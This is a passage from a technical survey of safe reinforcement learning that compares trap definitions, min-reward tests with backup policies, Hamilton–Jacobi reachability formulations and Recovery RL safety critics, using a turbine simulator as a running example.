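The last row shows the most serious problem with using traps as a safety test. Suppose a cautious action earns 0.9 per step forever, while a risky one earns 1 per step with probability 0.95 and otherwise wrecks the turbine. Their long-run values are 0.9 and 0.95. The cautious action is therefore the trap, because it permanently gives up expected value. Kosoy's definition doesn't account for harm separately, so a large enough gain can outweigh any risk of harm.

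Traps show why trial and error fails without help. Suppose the agent could be in either this environment or a second one where $a$ and $b$ have swapped roles. It must make its first choice before it has any evidence, and the wrong choice is permanent, so every algorithm has regret proportional to time in at least one of the two environments. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) call this the "Heaven or Hell" problem in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*.

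Most theory avoids the problem of irreversible harm by assuming that every mistake is recoverable, or by judging the agent only on how well it acts from the state it has reached. Plaut and colleagues point out that an agent in Hell is a success by the second standard, because no action there is better than any other. Kosoy adds that algorithms designed to do well by this standard eventually enter every trap they encounter.

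Kosoy's solution is to give the agent an adviser who never enters traps and has at least some fixed chance of picking a long-run optimal action. The agent keeps a list of hypotheses about the environment and the adviser. It takes an action itself only if, under every hypothesis it has not ruled out, the adviser might have chosen that action. Otherwise it lets the adviser act. If the planning horizon $1/(1-\gamma)$ becomes 16 times longer, the bound on regret grows about eightfold and the number of requests for help about doubles, so both shrink relative to the horizon.

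The proof covers only finitely many states, actions and hypotheses. Plaut and colleagues allow infinitely many states but assume that what the agent learns in one state carries over to similar ones. Their agent asks a mentor in unfamiliar situations, and its average reward approaches the mentor's. Kosoy's agent can do better than its adviser in the long run.

### A goal without a procedure

An adviser is useful because the definitions are hard to apply. One policy that avoids harm is enough to prove that a state is not supercritical, but proving that it is supercritical requires ruling out every policy. Checking every possibility was easy in BurnSim because the equations are exact and there were only nine short sequences, but over ten steps there are 59,049.

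If the dynamics are known and the number of states is manageable, working backwards is more efficient. Xiong, Du and Huang (2023), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints*, do this for runs of $H$ steps. Let $\mathcal U$ be the set of unsafe states and $\Delta_h(s, a)$ the set of states that can follow $(s, a)$ at step $h$. Then

$$\mathcal U_H = \mathcal U, \qquad \mathcal U_h = \mathcal U_{h+1} \cup \left\{s : \Delta_h(s, a) \cap \mathcal U_{h+1} \ne \emptyset \text{ for every action } a\right\}.$$

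A state joins the unsafe set at step $h$ if every action available there could lead to a state in the unsafe set at step $h+1$. An action at step $h$ is safe if none of its possible next states is in the unsafe set at step $h+1$. This calculation requires knowing which next states are possible, but not their probabilities.

An agent in an unknown environment doesn't have these sets. Xiong and colleagues' algorithm starts with all of them empty, so it treats every action as safe at first, and adds next states as it observes them. It discovers some dangers by running into them. They say that an agent that starts with no knowledge cannot avoid all violations. They prove that the total amount of violation grows roughly with the square root of the number of steps. If every unsafe state exceeds the threshold by at least some fixed margin, the total stops growing, apart from logarithmic factors.

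A learned model can replace the true dynamics if the method allows for the model's errors. Thomas and colleagues analyse a model that predicts a set of possible next states. They compute the value of each action as if the worst state in the set always followed. As long as the set always contains the true next state, this value never exceeds the true value. If some action's value is at least $r_{\min}/(1-\gamma)$, the worst that a safe run could earn, the action with the highest value is safe. Their working algorithm averages over several models instead, because taking the worst case made the agent too cautious to explore.

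*Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* counts a state as safe only if some policy can avoid both real failures and regions where the model's predictions are unreliable. As the agent gathers data, the reliable region grows and the method's safety filter permits more actions. On a simulated cart with a pole and a two-legged walker, the method had about a hundredth as many failures during training as established methods. The filter can still permit unsafe actions if the model is wrong inside the region marked as reliable.

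An easier option is to change the definition. *Feature-Based Interpretable Reinforcement Learning based on State-Transition Models* (2021) calls a state supercritical if no *known* policy avoids failure. This can be checked, but the label then depends on which policies engineers have tried. Someone whose only known policy holds the fuel constant would call the turbine supercritical at fuel 0.6 and humming 5.4, and would have to withdraw the label after discovering that cutting the fuel avoids failure.

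### Finding every unsafe pair by trial

Under some conditions, an agent can find all the unsafe state-action pairs without a model, if it is allowed to do damage while learning. Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021) prove in *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty* that this takes finite time on average. Castellano, Bazerque and Mallada (2020) had introduced the basic method in *Assured RL*, but without the time bound.

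The agent receives a damage signal $D$ at each step, which is 1 if the transition did harm and 0 otherwise. A *barrier function* $B^*(s, a)$ is 0 if some later policy avoids damage with probability 1, and $-\infty$ if none does. $B^*$ is $-\infty$ for exactly the fatal and supercritical actions that Hans and colleagues describe, with harm defined by the damage signal instead of the reward threshold.

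The algorithm learns $B^*$ as follows:

1. It sets $B(s, a) = 0$ for every pair, so that everything counts as safe.
2. It picks a pair at random from those still at 0, and observes one transition from it.
3. It sets the pair to $-\infty$ if the transition did damage, or if every action in the next state is already at $-\infty$.
4. It returns to step 2.

The algorithm works backwards from damage. It first marks state-action pairs that cause damage immediately as unsafe, then pairs that lead to states where every action is unsafe, and so on. It never marks a safe pair as unsafe, provided the damage signal gives no false alarms. A single false alarm would rule out a pair permanently, because the algorithm never tries that pair again.

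If $T$ is the number of trials until the algorithm has found every unsafe pair, then

$$\mathbb{E}[T] \le (L + 1)\,\frac{|\mathcal S||\mathcal A|}{\rho}\,\log\left(|\mathcal S||\mathcal A| + 1\right).$$

Here $|\mathcal S|$ and $|\mathcal A|$ are the numbers of states and actions, $\rho$ is a lower bound on every nonzero transition probability, and $L$ is the lag, the longest time damage can take to appear after an unsafe action. With 100 states, 4 actions, $\rho = 0.1$ and $L = 5$, the bound is about 208,000 trials, taking logarithms to base 2, and with $\rho = 0.001$ it rises to about 21 million. Castellano and colleagues describe the bound as loose, and argue that the task is still much easier than finding the best policy. Damage from a state-action pair has to be observed only once, while comparing two good actions requires accurate averages.

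This is compatible with the Heaven or Hell problem because the two results rest on different assumptions. The algorithm can try any state-action pair at any time, as if someone repaired the turbine and set its fuel and humming to chosen values after every step. In Kosoy's example, it would try $b$, incur the damage if the designer has labelled it as damage, and continue from any state it chose. An agent with only one turbine cannot do this. The theorem also requires finitely many states, but BurnSim's humming is continuous.

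The same bound limits how often the algorithm tries an unsafe pair, which Castellano and colleagues call its *exposure*. Exposure is finite but not zero, so the method suits a simulator or a cheap robot better than a power plant.

A simulated robot learned the barrier over two million episodes of moving through a square room with an obstacle in the middle. Dividing position, heading and action into steps gave 28,224 state-action pairs. A second robot then used the barrier while learning to reach a goal. It reached the goal in all 100 test runs at each stage of training, while a standard agent without the barrier still failed in about half of them after 50,000 episodes. The comparison doesn't count the two million episodes used to learn the barrier, so it shows only how much it helps to know the unsafe pairs in advance.

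Continuous states bring a mathematical difficulty, which Castellano, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Learning safety critics via a non-contractive binary Bellman operator*, examine for systems without randomness. They write $b(s, a) = 1$ for unsafe and 0 for safe, and $i(s) = 1$ if $s$ is itself a failure. The correct labels satisfy

$$b(s, a) = i(s) + (1 - i(s)) \min_{a'} b(s', a').$$

But other labels also satisfy the equation. For a harmless state whose only action is to stay there, it reduces to $b = b$, which holds for both 0 and 1. Labelling every pair in the system as unsafe is always a solution.

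The errors are at least on the cautious side. Every exact solution, except the one that rejects everything, marks out a region where the agent can stay forever without failing, though the region may leave out some safe states. A common alternative is to add a discount factor, which makes the solution unique but makes the distinction between safe and unsafe less clear. Castellano and colleagues keep the original equation and give the neural network some states known in advance to be safe. In their experiments, this helped stop the network from labelling everything unsafe.

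## Unsafe because of the worst reward to come under a backup policy

The best policy is usually unknown, but engineers can run the backup policy and observe the results. Hans and colleagues therefore judge an action by the lowest reward that would follow if the backup policy took over immediately after it.

### The min-reward test

Suppose the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and the backup policy $\mu$ chooses every later action. If the resulting rewards are $r_0, r_1, r_2, \dots$, the *min-reward* of the state-action pair is

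$$R^\mu_{\min}(s, a) = \min(r_0, r_1, r_2, \dots).$$

The reward $r_0$ is for the action itself. The action is unsafe if its min-reward is below the safety threshold $\tau$. When rewards depend partly on chance, a worst-case test uses the lowest reward in any possible reward sequence.

An action that passes the test cannot be fatal or supercritical, because at least one policy, the backup policy, avoids harm after it. An action that fails may be supercritical, or a different policy may still be able to avoid harm after it.

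BurnSim's backup policy cuts the fuel whenever it is above 0.4. At a fuel level of 0.6 and humming of 4.5, with $\tau = -1$, the test gives these results:

| Action | Rewards, beginning with the action's own | Min-reward | Test | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decrease | 0.27, 0.06, 0.05, 0.15, … | 0.048 | passes | safe |
| Keep | 0.32, −0.15, −0.36, −0.30, … | −0.364 | passes | critical |
| Increase | 0.38, −0.46, −1.11, −1.32, −1.07, … | −1.324 | fails | supercritical |

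"Keep" passes although it is graded critical. Hans and colleagues give some support to both verdicts. They say the aim is never to observe a supercritical state, and "keep" does not lead to one. But they also want the agent to explore only actions that the safety function rates as safe, and by their definitions a critical action is not safe.

The practical difference is how much the filter relies on a prompt takeover. Suppose the task policy repeatedly proposes "keep". The second "keep" has a min-reward of −0.976, so it passes by 0.024. The third has a min-reward of −1.86, so the filter refuses it and the backup policy takes over. This prevents damage if the filter is exact and the takeover is instant. But after the second "keep", cutting the fuel is the only action that still avoids damage, so one lost command would damage the turbine. A filter that also refused critical actions would have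 started cutting two steps earlier.

A designer could try to gain this margin by raising the cut-off, for example from −1 to −0.3, which would refuse "keep" in the state above. But no cut-off reproduces the grades everywhere. At a fuel level of 0.50 and humming of 7.1, "decrease" has a min-reward of −0.78, yet it is a safe action because it leads to a state where no single mistake makes harm unavoidable. Any cut-off strict enough to refuse "keep" in the first state would also refuse "decrease" here. The mismatch arises because the min-reward measures how close the rewards come to the threshold, while the grades depend on whether the system can still avoid harm after a mistake.

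### Which parts of a run give valid samples

Hans and colleagues say that engineers can rarely specify a safety function in advance. Their agent learns one from *min-reward samples* $(s, a, r_{\min})$, which it collects while exploring.

Under the definition, a sample for an action is valid only if the backup policy chose every action after it. Suppose the agent starts at a fuel level of 0.50 and humming of 1, raises the fuel four times, and then hands over to the backup policy. The lowest reward in the whole run is 0.29. This is a valid sample for the fourth raise, because the backup policy took over immediately afterwards. Each action of the backup policy also has a valid sample, which is the lowest reward from that action onwards.

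The first three raises give no valid samples, because more raises followed them. If the backup policy had taken over after the first raise, the lowest reward would have been 0.62. Recording 0.29 for that raise would make the agent too cautious.

The same mistake can also make the agent take too much risk. Suppose a slow backup controller holds the fuel constant for two steps before starting to cut it. If the agent starts at fuel 0.6 and humming 4.5, chooses "keep", and then cuts the fuel itself, the lowest reward is −0.36. If the slow controller took over after "keep" instead, the lowest reward would be −1.86. Using −0.36 as the sample would therefore mark "keep" as safe even though the backup controller could not prevent the damage.

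The agent also has to record for long enough. After "increase" in the same state, damage appears only in the third reward. If the agent stopped recording after one backup action, the min-reward would be −0.46 and "increase" would pass as safe.

A sample below $\tau$ exists only if the turbine has already suffered damage. Successful safe exploration therefore gives only samples at or above −1, and the agent has to predict lower values than any it has seen. For these predictions, Hans and colleagues fit a quadratic function of fuel and humming to the samples by least squares. A quadratic is plausible for BurnSim, where the worst reward declines gradually as fuel and humming rise. They leave estimating the function's errors to future work.

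### The 2008 experiments

Even with a safety function and a backup policy, Hans and colleagues advise against moving freely through the state space. Their agent expands the explored area one level at a time:

1. The starting state, which must be safe, has level 0.
2. The agent tries every action that the safety function rates as safe in the states of the current level.
3. A new state that it reaches by exploring gets a level one higher than the state before it. A new state that it meets while the backup policy is in control gets the same level as the state before it.
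4. When no permitted actions remain untried at the current level, the agent moves up to the next one.

The backup policy takes over when the agent reaches an unknown state and cannot choose a safe action.

The agent also needs a way back to states with untried actions. In one experiment, it searched a graph of the transitions it had already seen, with humming rounded to the nearest 0.02. This search works only for small problems without randomness. In another experiment, the agent grouped similar states into clusters and used reinforcement learning to plan its route, with a reward of 1 for reaching a target cluster and 0 otherwise.

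The two experiments also used different backup policies. The graph-based agent used the fixed rule described above, which stands for an existing plant controller that is safe but not optimal. The other agent used a policy learned from 324 transitions that a teacher had generated. Neither agent damaged the turbine, and each explored much of the state space.

Hans and colleagues then used the collected data to compute policies for running the turbine. One method was dynamic programming, and the other was neural fitted Q-iteration, which trains a neural network on a fixed set of transitions. The best possible policy earns 1.166 per step on average, and the policies computed from the collected data came close:

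| Source of the data | Average reward with neural fitted Q-iteration | Average reward with dynamic programming |
|---|---|---|
| Graph-based exploration, fixed backup | 1.166 | 1.164 |
| Cluster-based exploration, learned backup | 1.166 | 1.132 |

A constant fuel level can earn at most 1 per step in the long run, because the humming grows without limit at any level above 0.5. To earn more, all four policies have to raise the fuel above 0.5 for a while and cut it again in time. The data covered enough of the risky region for the policies to learn this.

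The agent with the learned backup policy explored a smaller area. Hans and colleagues attribute this to the short teacher run, which left the backup policy less safe than it could have been. A weak backup policy makes a correct min-reward test stricter, but not unsafe. Under the slow controller, for example, the min-reward of "keep" falls from −0.36 to −1.86, so the agent must refuse an action that a faster controller would make acceptable. "Decrease" still passes, with −0.39. However, the experiments changed both the backup policy and the route planning, so they do not isolate the effect of the backup policy.

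Siemens, where all four researchers worked, also patented the approach. The patent, *Method for the computer-assisted exploration of states of a technical system*, combines a safety function with a "feedback rule" and covers simulations and real plants.

### The best attainable worst reward

Hans and colleagues learned the backup policy with a modified Bellman equation. An ordinary value function adds up the rewards, so a policy that maximises it may incur one disastrous reward if enough good ones make up for it. Their backup policy instead maximises the lowest reward to come.

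The equation follows from splitting a run after its first step:

$$\min(r_0, r_1, r_2, \dots) = \min\bigl(r_0,\ \min(r_1, r_2, \dots)\bigr).$$

The inner minimum is the worst reward from the next state onwards. An agent that wants to make it as high as possible picks the next action $a'$ with the highest value. If several next states are possible, the agent has to assume the worst one. This gives

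$$Q_{\min}(s, a) = \min_{s'} \min\left[r(s, a, s'),\ \max_{a'} Q_{\min}(s', a')\right].$$

Replacing the maximum with the backup policy's own choice, $Q_{\min}(s', \mu(s'))$, gives the matching equation for the min-reward under $\mu$.

In the BurnSim state above, the best attainable worst reward is 0.059 for "decrease", −0.364 for "keep" and −1.324 for "increase". The fixed backup policy achieves the same values for "keep" and "increase", and a slightly lower value of 0.048 for "decrease".

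The small difference for "decrease" shows a weakness in the objective. The policy with the best worst reward lowers the fuel to 0.50 and leaves it there, which earns 0.059 at every step but keeps the humming at 4.95 forever. Cutting the fuel further would reduce the humming, but the reward would fall to 0.048 on the way. Because the objective counts only the worst reward, the best policy prevents damage but does not return the turbine to a quiet state.

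### Many solutions in a harmless loop

The equation also shares a problem with the binary safety labels of Castellano and colleagues: it has many solutions. In a state whose only action leads back to it with a reward of 0, the worst reward to come is 0, but the equation becomes

$$Q = \min(0, Q),$$

and every number from 0 downwards satisfies it. With $\tau = -1$, the solution $Q = -5$ labels a harmless loop as unsafe. An algorithm that starts from −5 stays there, since each update replaces −5 with $\min(0, -5)$. An algorithm that starts from +5 gets the right answer after one update.

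As with those labels, exact solutions can be wrong only by being too cautious. The equation keeps the value of a state-action pair at or below both its reward and the value of the best next action, so an agent that always takes that best action never receives a reward lower than the value at the start.

Engineers who know the dynamics can start the calculation from suitable values. This is standard in *Hamilton–Jacobi reachability analysis*, a branch of control theory that calculates the states from which a system can enter or avoid a given region. Akametalu, Ghosh and colleagues (2018) explain in *A Minimum Discounted Reward Hamilton-Jacobi Formulation for Computing Reachable Sets* that the calculation needs a particular starting point because its update is not a *contraction*. A contraction brings any two sets of estimates closer together by at least a fixed factor, so repeated updates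 converge to a single solution from any starting point. The ordinary update for discounted returns is a contraction whose fixed factor is the discount factor $\gamma$.

### Discounting a minimum

Multiplying later rewards by powers of $\gamma$, as for ordinary returns, is an unreliable repair because it can make later rewards matter more. Discounting should make them matter less, which in a minimum means raising them. Multiplying by $\gamma$ raises negative rewards but lowers positive ones. If a system earns 1 at every step forever, its discounted rewards approach 0, so its worst reward appears to be 0 instead of 1.

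Akametalu and colleagues solve this by first subtracting an upper bound $L$ on the reward, so that every number is zero or negative. They discount the shifted rewards, take the minimum and add $L$ back. In discrete time, the value of a run is

$$L + \min_{k \ge 0}\ \gamma^k (r_k - L).$$

For the run with a constant reward of 1, this gives 1, as it should.

A later version has become the usual starting point in reinforcement learning. Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging hamilton-jacobi safety analysis and reinforcement learning*, combine the current reward with the worst reward to come. For a system without randomness, and with rewards attached to transitions as in BurnSim, their equation becomes

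$$Q(s, a) = (1 - \gamma)\, r + \gamma \min\left[r,\ \max_{a'} Q(s', a')\right].$$

We can read $\gamma$ as the probability that the run continues. The current reward $r$ always counts, and later rewards count only if the run continues.

In the loop with zero reward, the equation is now $Q = \gamma \min(0, Q)$, and 0 is its only solution. With $\gamma = 0.9$, an initial estimate of −5 becomes −4.5, then −4.05, and so on towards 0. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the error takes 69 updates to halve.

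The price is that both discounted versions can make delayed harm look less serious. These are the values of "increase" in the BurnSim state if the backup policy acts afterwards, with $L = 4$ for the shifted version:

| Discount factor | Shifted minimum (2018) | Mixture with current reward (2019) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.38 | −0.82 |
| 0.9 | −0.14 | −1.06 |
| 0.99 | −1.17 | −1.30 |
| 1 (no discount) | −1.32 | −1.32 |

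At $\gamma = 0.8$, both versions classify as safe an action that damages the turbine three steps later. Discounting makes the values too optimistic, whereas incorrect solutions of the undiscounted equation are too cautious. Training therefore often starts with a lower $\gamma$ and raises it towards 1.

Fisac and colleagues checked values from Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, against analytic and numerical solutions. They also learned safe sets and control policies for simulated systems with up to 18 state dimensions. Methods that divide the state space into a grid are impractical at that size.

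*Formalizing the Relationship between Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) replaces the minimum over time with a cost that accumulates along the run, and proves that the total is negative for exactly the states from which the system can reach a target region. A discounted version of its update is a contraction.

The sign conventions in this literature vary. Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, use a *safety margin* that is negative in case of harm, while Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *λ-Reachability*, use a signal that is positive in case of harm. For the same "increase" action, the conventions translate as follows:

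| Source | Quantity | Worst value over time | Unsafe if | "Increase" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hans and colleagues | reward $r$ | lowest | below $\tau$ | −1.32 |
| Rao and colleagues | margin $g = r - \tau$ | lowest | below 0 | −0.32 |
| Chen and colleagues | signal $\ell = \tau - r$ | highest | above 0 | 0.32 |

### Judging the task policy itself

The same recursion can evaluate a policy that has no backup. *TAIL-Safe* (Ahmed and Begum, 2026) applies it to robot arms that learn to pick up objects by imitating human demonstrations. The continuation policy is the task policy itself, so a negative value means that the robot is likely to fail if it carries on, even if a good backup policy could still save the attempt.

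At each step, a score $h(s, a)$ combines three measures: whether the camera can see the object, whether the scene resembles the demonstrations, and whether the gripper is well placed for a grasp. A small neural network adjusts the weights as the task progresses, since the gripper inevitably blocks the camera's view during a grasp. The safety value is

$$Q^\pi(s, a) = \min\bigl(h(s, a),\ \gamma\, Q^\pi(s', \pi(s'))\bigr).$$

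This is the simple discount that Akametalu and colleagues warn about. It does less damage here because the threshold is zero and the runs are short. Multiplying a number by $\gamma$ never changes its sign, so in a run without randomness a later failure still gives a negative value. The value does shrink, and with $\gamma = 0.99$, a final score of +1 or −1 counts as only 0.37 or −0.37 a hundred steps earlier.

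Ahmed and Begum collected about 500 runs per task in a visual simulation of the robot's workspace, and about 40% of the runs failed. They compute training targets by working backwards through each complete run, much as Hans and colleagues compute min-rewards from complete takeovers. If the value of a proposed action is negative, the system adjusts the action in up to ten small steps that increase the value.

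The robot had to pick a particular candy from a cluttered table, or move an object into a bowl, after the researchers had shifted or turned the objects. It succeeded in 20 to 25% of runs without the safety system and in 100% with it, both in simulation and on the real robot. The lower rates are approximate, since 25% of the 50 real runs would be 12.5 runs.

Among steps where the one-step score $h$ looked good, the long-term value was much better than $h$ at identifying the runs that later failed. It separated them from the other runs by 0.93 standard deviations, compared with 0.29 for $h$. Over all steps, the two measures separated safe from unsafe steps equally well.

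A comparison network trained only to classify steps as safe or unsafe detected danger well but was poor at correcting unsafe actions. Its output was almost flat in the unsafe region, and following its slope led to a safe action in only 6.9% of cases. Ahmed and Begum therefore train their value function to peak at demonstrated actions and slope away from them. The safety system still fails when shifts are larger than those in training, and the simulation predicted success for 8% of the grasps that failed in reality.

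### Looking further ahead

Complete runs are not always available. Chen and colleagues learn the safety values of policies for a humanoid robot with 37 joints, where a push may cause a fall many steps later. Fisac and colleagues' update carries information about a fall only one step backward at a time, and it relies on estimates that are poor early in training.

Chen and colleagues instead look a random number of steps $n$ ahead, and take the worst signal seen on the way:

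$$y = \max\left(\ell_t, \ell_{t+1}, \dots, \ell_{t+n-1}, b\right).$$

The number $b$ stands for everything after those steps. With probability $\delta^n$, $b$ is the current estimate for the state reached. Otherwise, $b$ is the lowest possible signal, which does not affect the maximum. The parameter $\lambda$ sets the average number of steps to $1/(1-\lambda)$, which is 100 for $\lambda = 0.99$ and 2 for $\lambda = 0.5$.

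This update is a contraction for any $\delta$ below 1, and its solution approaches the true worst signal as $\lambda$ approaches 1. With $\delta = \lambda = 0.99$, one exact update at least halves the largest error, whereas the discounted one-step update with $\gamma = 0.99$ is guaranteed to reduce it by only 1%. For $\lambda$ below 1, the solution can still be too optimistic, because it never exceeds the true worst signal.

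The next table compares the discounted one-step method with λ-Reachability at $\lambda = 0.99$. "Warning time" is the share of the time before a violation during which the learned value indicates danger. "Missed danger" is the share of states that lead to a violation but whose learned value indicates safety.

| Task | Warning time: one-step | Warning time: λ-Reachability | Missed danger: one-step | Missed danger: λ-Reachability |
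|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance on flat ground, simulated | 22% | 100% | 49% | 0.2% |
| Balance on rough ground, simulated | 22% | 98% | 60% | 6% |
| Avoiding obstacles, simulated | 23% | 99% | 60% | 6% |
| Balance on flat ground, real robot | 62% | 81% | 45% | 20% |
| Avoiding obstacles, real robot | 14% | 74% | 72% | 31% |

The one-step method's poor results seem to come mainly from its short look-ahead rather than from the discount. When Chen and colleagues set $\lambda = 0$, which also looks one step ahead but without $\gamma$, the simulated results were almost as bad. λ-Reachability trained for only 2,000 steps, so the comparison may reflect how fast each method learns more than how accurate it could eventually become.

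A longer look-ahead was not always better. On the real robot on flat ground, the shorter look-ahead of $\lambda = 0.5$ gave slightly more warning time than $\lambda = 0.99$ and missed slightly less danger. Chen and colleagues suggest that noisy sensors make distant predictions from simulation less reliable. The labels are also imperfect because Chen and colleagues assume that a robot in a safe state at the end of a recording stays safe forever.

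### Capping the task value

A min-reward filter leaves the task policy unchanged and intervenes when it proposes an unsafe action. Rao and colleagues object that a task policy trained without regard to safety may keep pushing against the boundary, which makes the interventions abrupt and jittery. They put the safety value into the task's own equation instead. Their full version includes an adversary that disturbs the system. Without it, the equation is

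$$Q(s, a) = (1 - \gamma)\min(r, g) + \gamma \min\left[r + \mathbb{E}\max_{a'} Q(s', a'),\ Q^{\text{safe}}_\pi(s, a)\right].$$

Here $Q^{\text{safe}}_\pi$ is the discounted worst margin if the policy $\pi$ being trained keeps acting. The safety value caps the task value. With $\gamma$ close to 1, an action with a return of 50 and a safety value of −2 is worth about −2, while an action with a return of 30 and a safety value of 100 is worth about 30. More reward therefore cannot compensate for a negative safety value, whereas a penalty included in the reward works only if it is large enough to outweigh the rest of the reward.

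The units matter, however. If two safe actions have returns of 30 and 40 but safety values of 0.5 and 0.4, the cap makes the agent prefer the action with the lower return. Rao and colleagues therefore multiply the safety margin by a constant $K$. A sufficient size is

$$K^* = \frac{(2 - \gamma)\, R_{\max}}{(1 - \gamma)\, \delta_\Omega},$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the highest reward for one step and $\delta_\Omega$ is the smallest safety value, before scaling, that the safe policies considered in the proof have in any state from which safety is possible. For $R_{\max} = 1$, $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\delta_\Omega = 0.1$, the margin has to be about 1,010 times larger. If $\delta_\Omega$ is zero, the proof gives no finite constant that is large enough.

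The safety value depends on the policy, and the policy depends on the capped task value, so the two values have to be learned together. The algorithm updates the safety value faster so that it keeps up with the changing policy. Rao and colleagues prove that learning converges to the highest return available to a safe policy if there are finitely many states and actions, learning starts close enough to a safe solution, and some other assumptions hold.

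They tested a neural-network version, JointSAC, in 11 simulated control tasks with an adversary. Each result comes from five training runs with 300 test runs each. JointSAC's average cost was at most 0.03 per run in every task. It also earned a higher return than a conventional safety filter in 10 of the 11 tasks, for example 3,267 against 1,170 for a hopping robot. The filter's average cost was zero in most tasks but reached 0.35 in one walking task.

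The proof's guarantee does not hold with neural networks, and a very large $K$ can make training unstable, so engineers have to tune $K$ by hand. The method also needs a continuous safety margin and full knowledge of the state. Even where the guarantee applies, it covers only the policy that training eventually produces, so an agent learning on a real turbine would still need a filter for the actions it tries during training.

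## Unsafe because the backup policy would probably fail

A worst-case test can reject every action when the backup policy can fail through bad luck. Suppose each command from the turbine's backup policy has a 1% chance of getting lost, leaving the fuel level unchanged. Enough lost commands in a row at a fuel level above 0.5 will damage the turbine. This can happen after any of the three actions at a fuel level of 0.6 and humming of 4.5, so a worst-case min-reward test rejects all three, even "decrease". Several methods therefore evaluate an action by its probability of harm or its expected cost.

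### Failure risk and its Bellman equation

The *failure risk* of a state-action pair is the probability of a later constraint violation if a stated continuation policy acts after the action. For the turbine with unreliable commands, and with the backup policy as the continuation policy, the risks are:

| Action | Lost commands that cause damage, before the fuel is down to 0.5 | Failure risk | Grade if no command gets lost |
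|---|---|---|---|
| Decrease | 4 | 1 in 100 million | safe |
| Keep | 2 | 0.03% | critical |
| Increase | 0 | 100% | supercritical |

The risks rank the actions in the same order as the grades, and also show how far apart the actions are. If the agent chooses "keep" a second time, the risk rises to 2%, because a single lost command is then enough to damage the turbine. This second "keep" narrowly passes the min-reward test, which assumes that every command arrives. A 1% limit on the failure risk allows the first "keep" but not the second.

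To calculate the risk, let $c(s)$ be 1 if the state $s$ violates a constraint and 0 otherwise, and let a run end at its first violation. The failure risk under a policy $\pi$ is

$$Q^\pi_{\text{risk}}(s, a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma_{\text{risk}}^k\, c(s_{t+k}) \,\middle|\, s_t = s,\ a_t = a\right].$$

At most one term of the sum is above zero, because the run stops there. With $\gamma_{\text{risk}} = 1$, the expected value is therefore exactly the probability of a violation. Splitting off the first step gives the Bellman equation

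$$Q^\pi_{\text{risk}}(s, a) = c(s) + (1 - c(s))\, \gamma_{\text{risk}}\, \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[Q^\pi_{\text{risk}}(s', a')\right],$$

where $\pi$ chooses the next action $a'$. The factor $1 - c(s)$ ends the calculation at a violation. A neural network trained to make the two sides agree on recorded transitions is a *safety critic*. It needs only a yes-or-no label for each state, which is easier to supply than a reward that falls gradually as danger approaches.

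A discount factor below 1 turns the probability of a violation into a score that also depends on when the violation happens. A violation that is certain to happen $k$ steps later has a score of $\gamma_{\text{risk}}^k$. A limit on the discounted risk therefore also determines how far ahead a violation can be and still make an action unsafe.

### Recovery RL

*Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) introduced a widely used filter based on this quantity. Its backup policy, called the recovery policy, is trained to minimise the failure risk. Both the recovery policy and the safety critic are first trained on recorded violations. For the navigation tasks, the researchers collected these by steering the agent into the nearest obstacle on purpose. For tasks with a gripper, they added random noise to its movements near a group of blocks, so that it often knocked one over.

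When the task policy proposes an action, the filter checks whether the pair belongs to the safe set

$$\mathcal{T}_{\text{safe}} = \left\{(s, a) : Q^\pi_{\text{risk}}(s, a) \le \varepsilon_{\text{risk}}\right\}.$$

If it does, the robot carries out the action. Otherwise, the recovery policy chooses one instead. All three networks keep learning from the robot's new experience.

Thananjeyan and colleagues tuned both the discount factor and the limit for each task. The last column below, calculated from their settings, gives the largest number of steps away a violation can be for the filter to refuse an action that is certain to cause it.

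| Task | $\gamma_{\text{risk}}$ | $\varepsilon_{\text{risk}}$ | Steps ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation around obstacles, first version | 0.8 | 0.3 | 5 |
| Maze | 0.5 | 0.15 | 2 |
| Lifting a block out of a group, with a learned model | 0.85 | 0.35 | 6 |
| Obstacle avoidance on a real robot | 0.55 | 0.05 | 5 |

The maze settings would allow the turbine's "increase" action, because the damage comes with the third transition and its discounted risk is only 0.5³ = 0.125. The other three settings would block it. But a discount factor can also be too high. As Thananjeyan and colleagues raised it, high risk values spread from the obstacles across the map, until the critic could hardly distinguish safe states from unsafe ones.

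### A verdict that changes as the task policy learns

Recovery RL measures the failure risk under the combined policy the robot runs, in which the task policy acts whenever the filter permits it. Whether an action counts as safe can therefore change when the task policy changes, even if the environment and the recovery policy stay the same.

Suppose an action has a 10% chance of toppling a block immediately. At the next step, the task policy can choose between a harmless move and a move with a 20% risk. With a limit of 25% and no discount, the filter allows both moves. If the task policy always picks the risky move, the first action has a failure risk of 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 28%, and the filter blocks it. Once the task policy learns to pick the harmless move, the risk falls to 10% and the filter allows the same action. If the risky move earns more reward, the task policy can instead learn to pick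 that one, and the filter then blocks the first action.

Under a backup policy that always makes the harmless move, the risk is 10% throughout. The backup policy's risk predicts whether a takeover straight after the action would succeed, so it is the more useful measure for a filter that can order a takeover at the next step. The combined policy's risk is more useful for reporting how dangerous the whole system is, because it predicts what will happen if the system carries on as usual.

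### What Recovery RL achieved

Thananjeyan and colleagues compared Recovery RL with five methods that train a single policy for both reward and safety. They scored each method by dividing its task successes by its constraint violations during training, after adding 1 to both numbers. In six simulated tasks, Recovery RL scored 2 to 20 times higher than the next best method. They also tested it on a real surgical robot, which had to guide its instrument to within 2 mm of a target without touching obstacles, using only camera images. Recovery RL scored 3 times higher on that task.

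This score is very sensitive to each violation when violations are rare. A method with 100 successes scores 101 with no violations and 50.5 with one, so a score 20 times higher does not mean one twentieth of the violations. Even so, the version of Recovery RL that plans with a learned model had both the most successes and the fewest violations on the main block-lifting task.

Performance was much worse without training on the recorded violations in advance, though in the block-lifting task 1,000 recorded transitions worked well instead of the usual 20,000.

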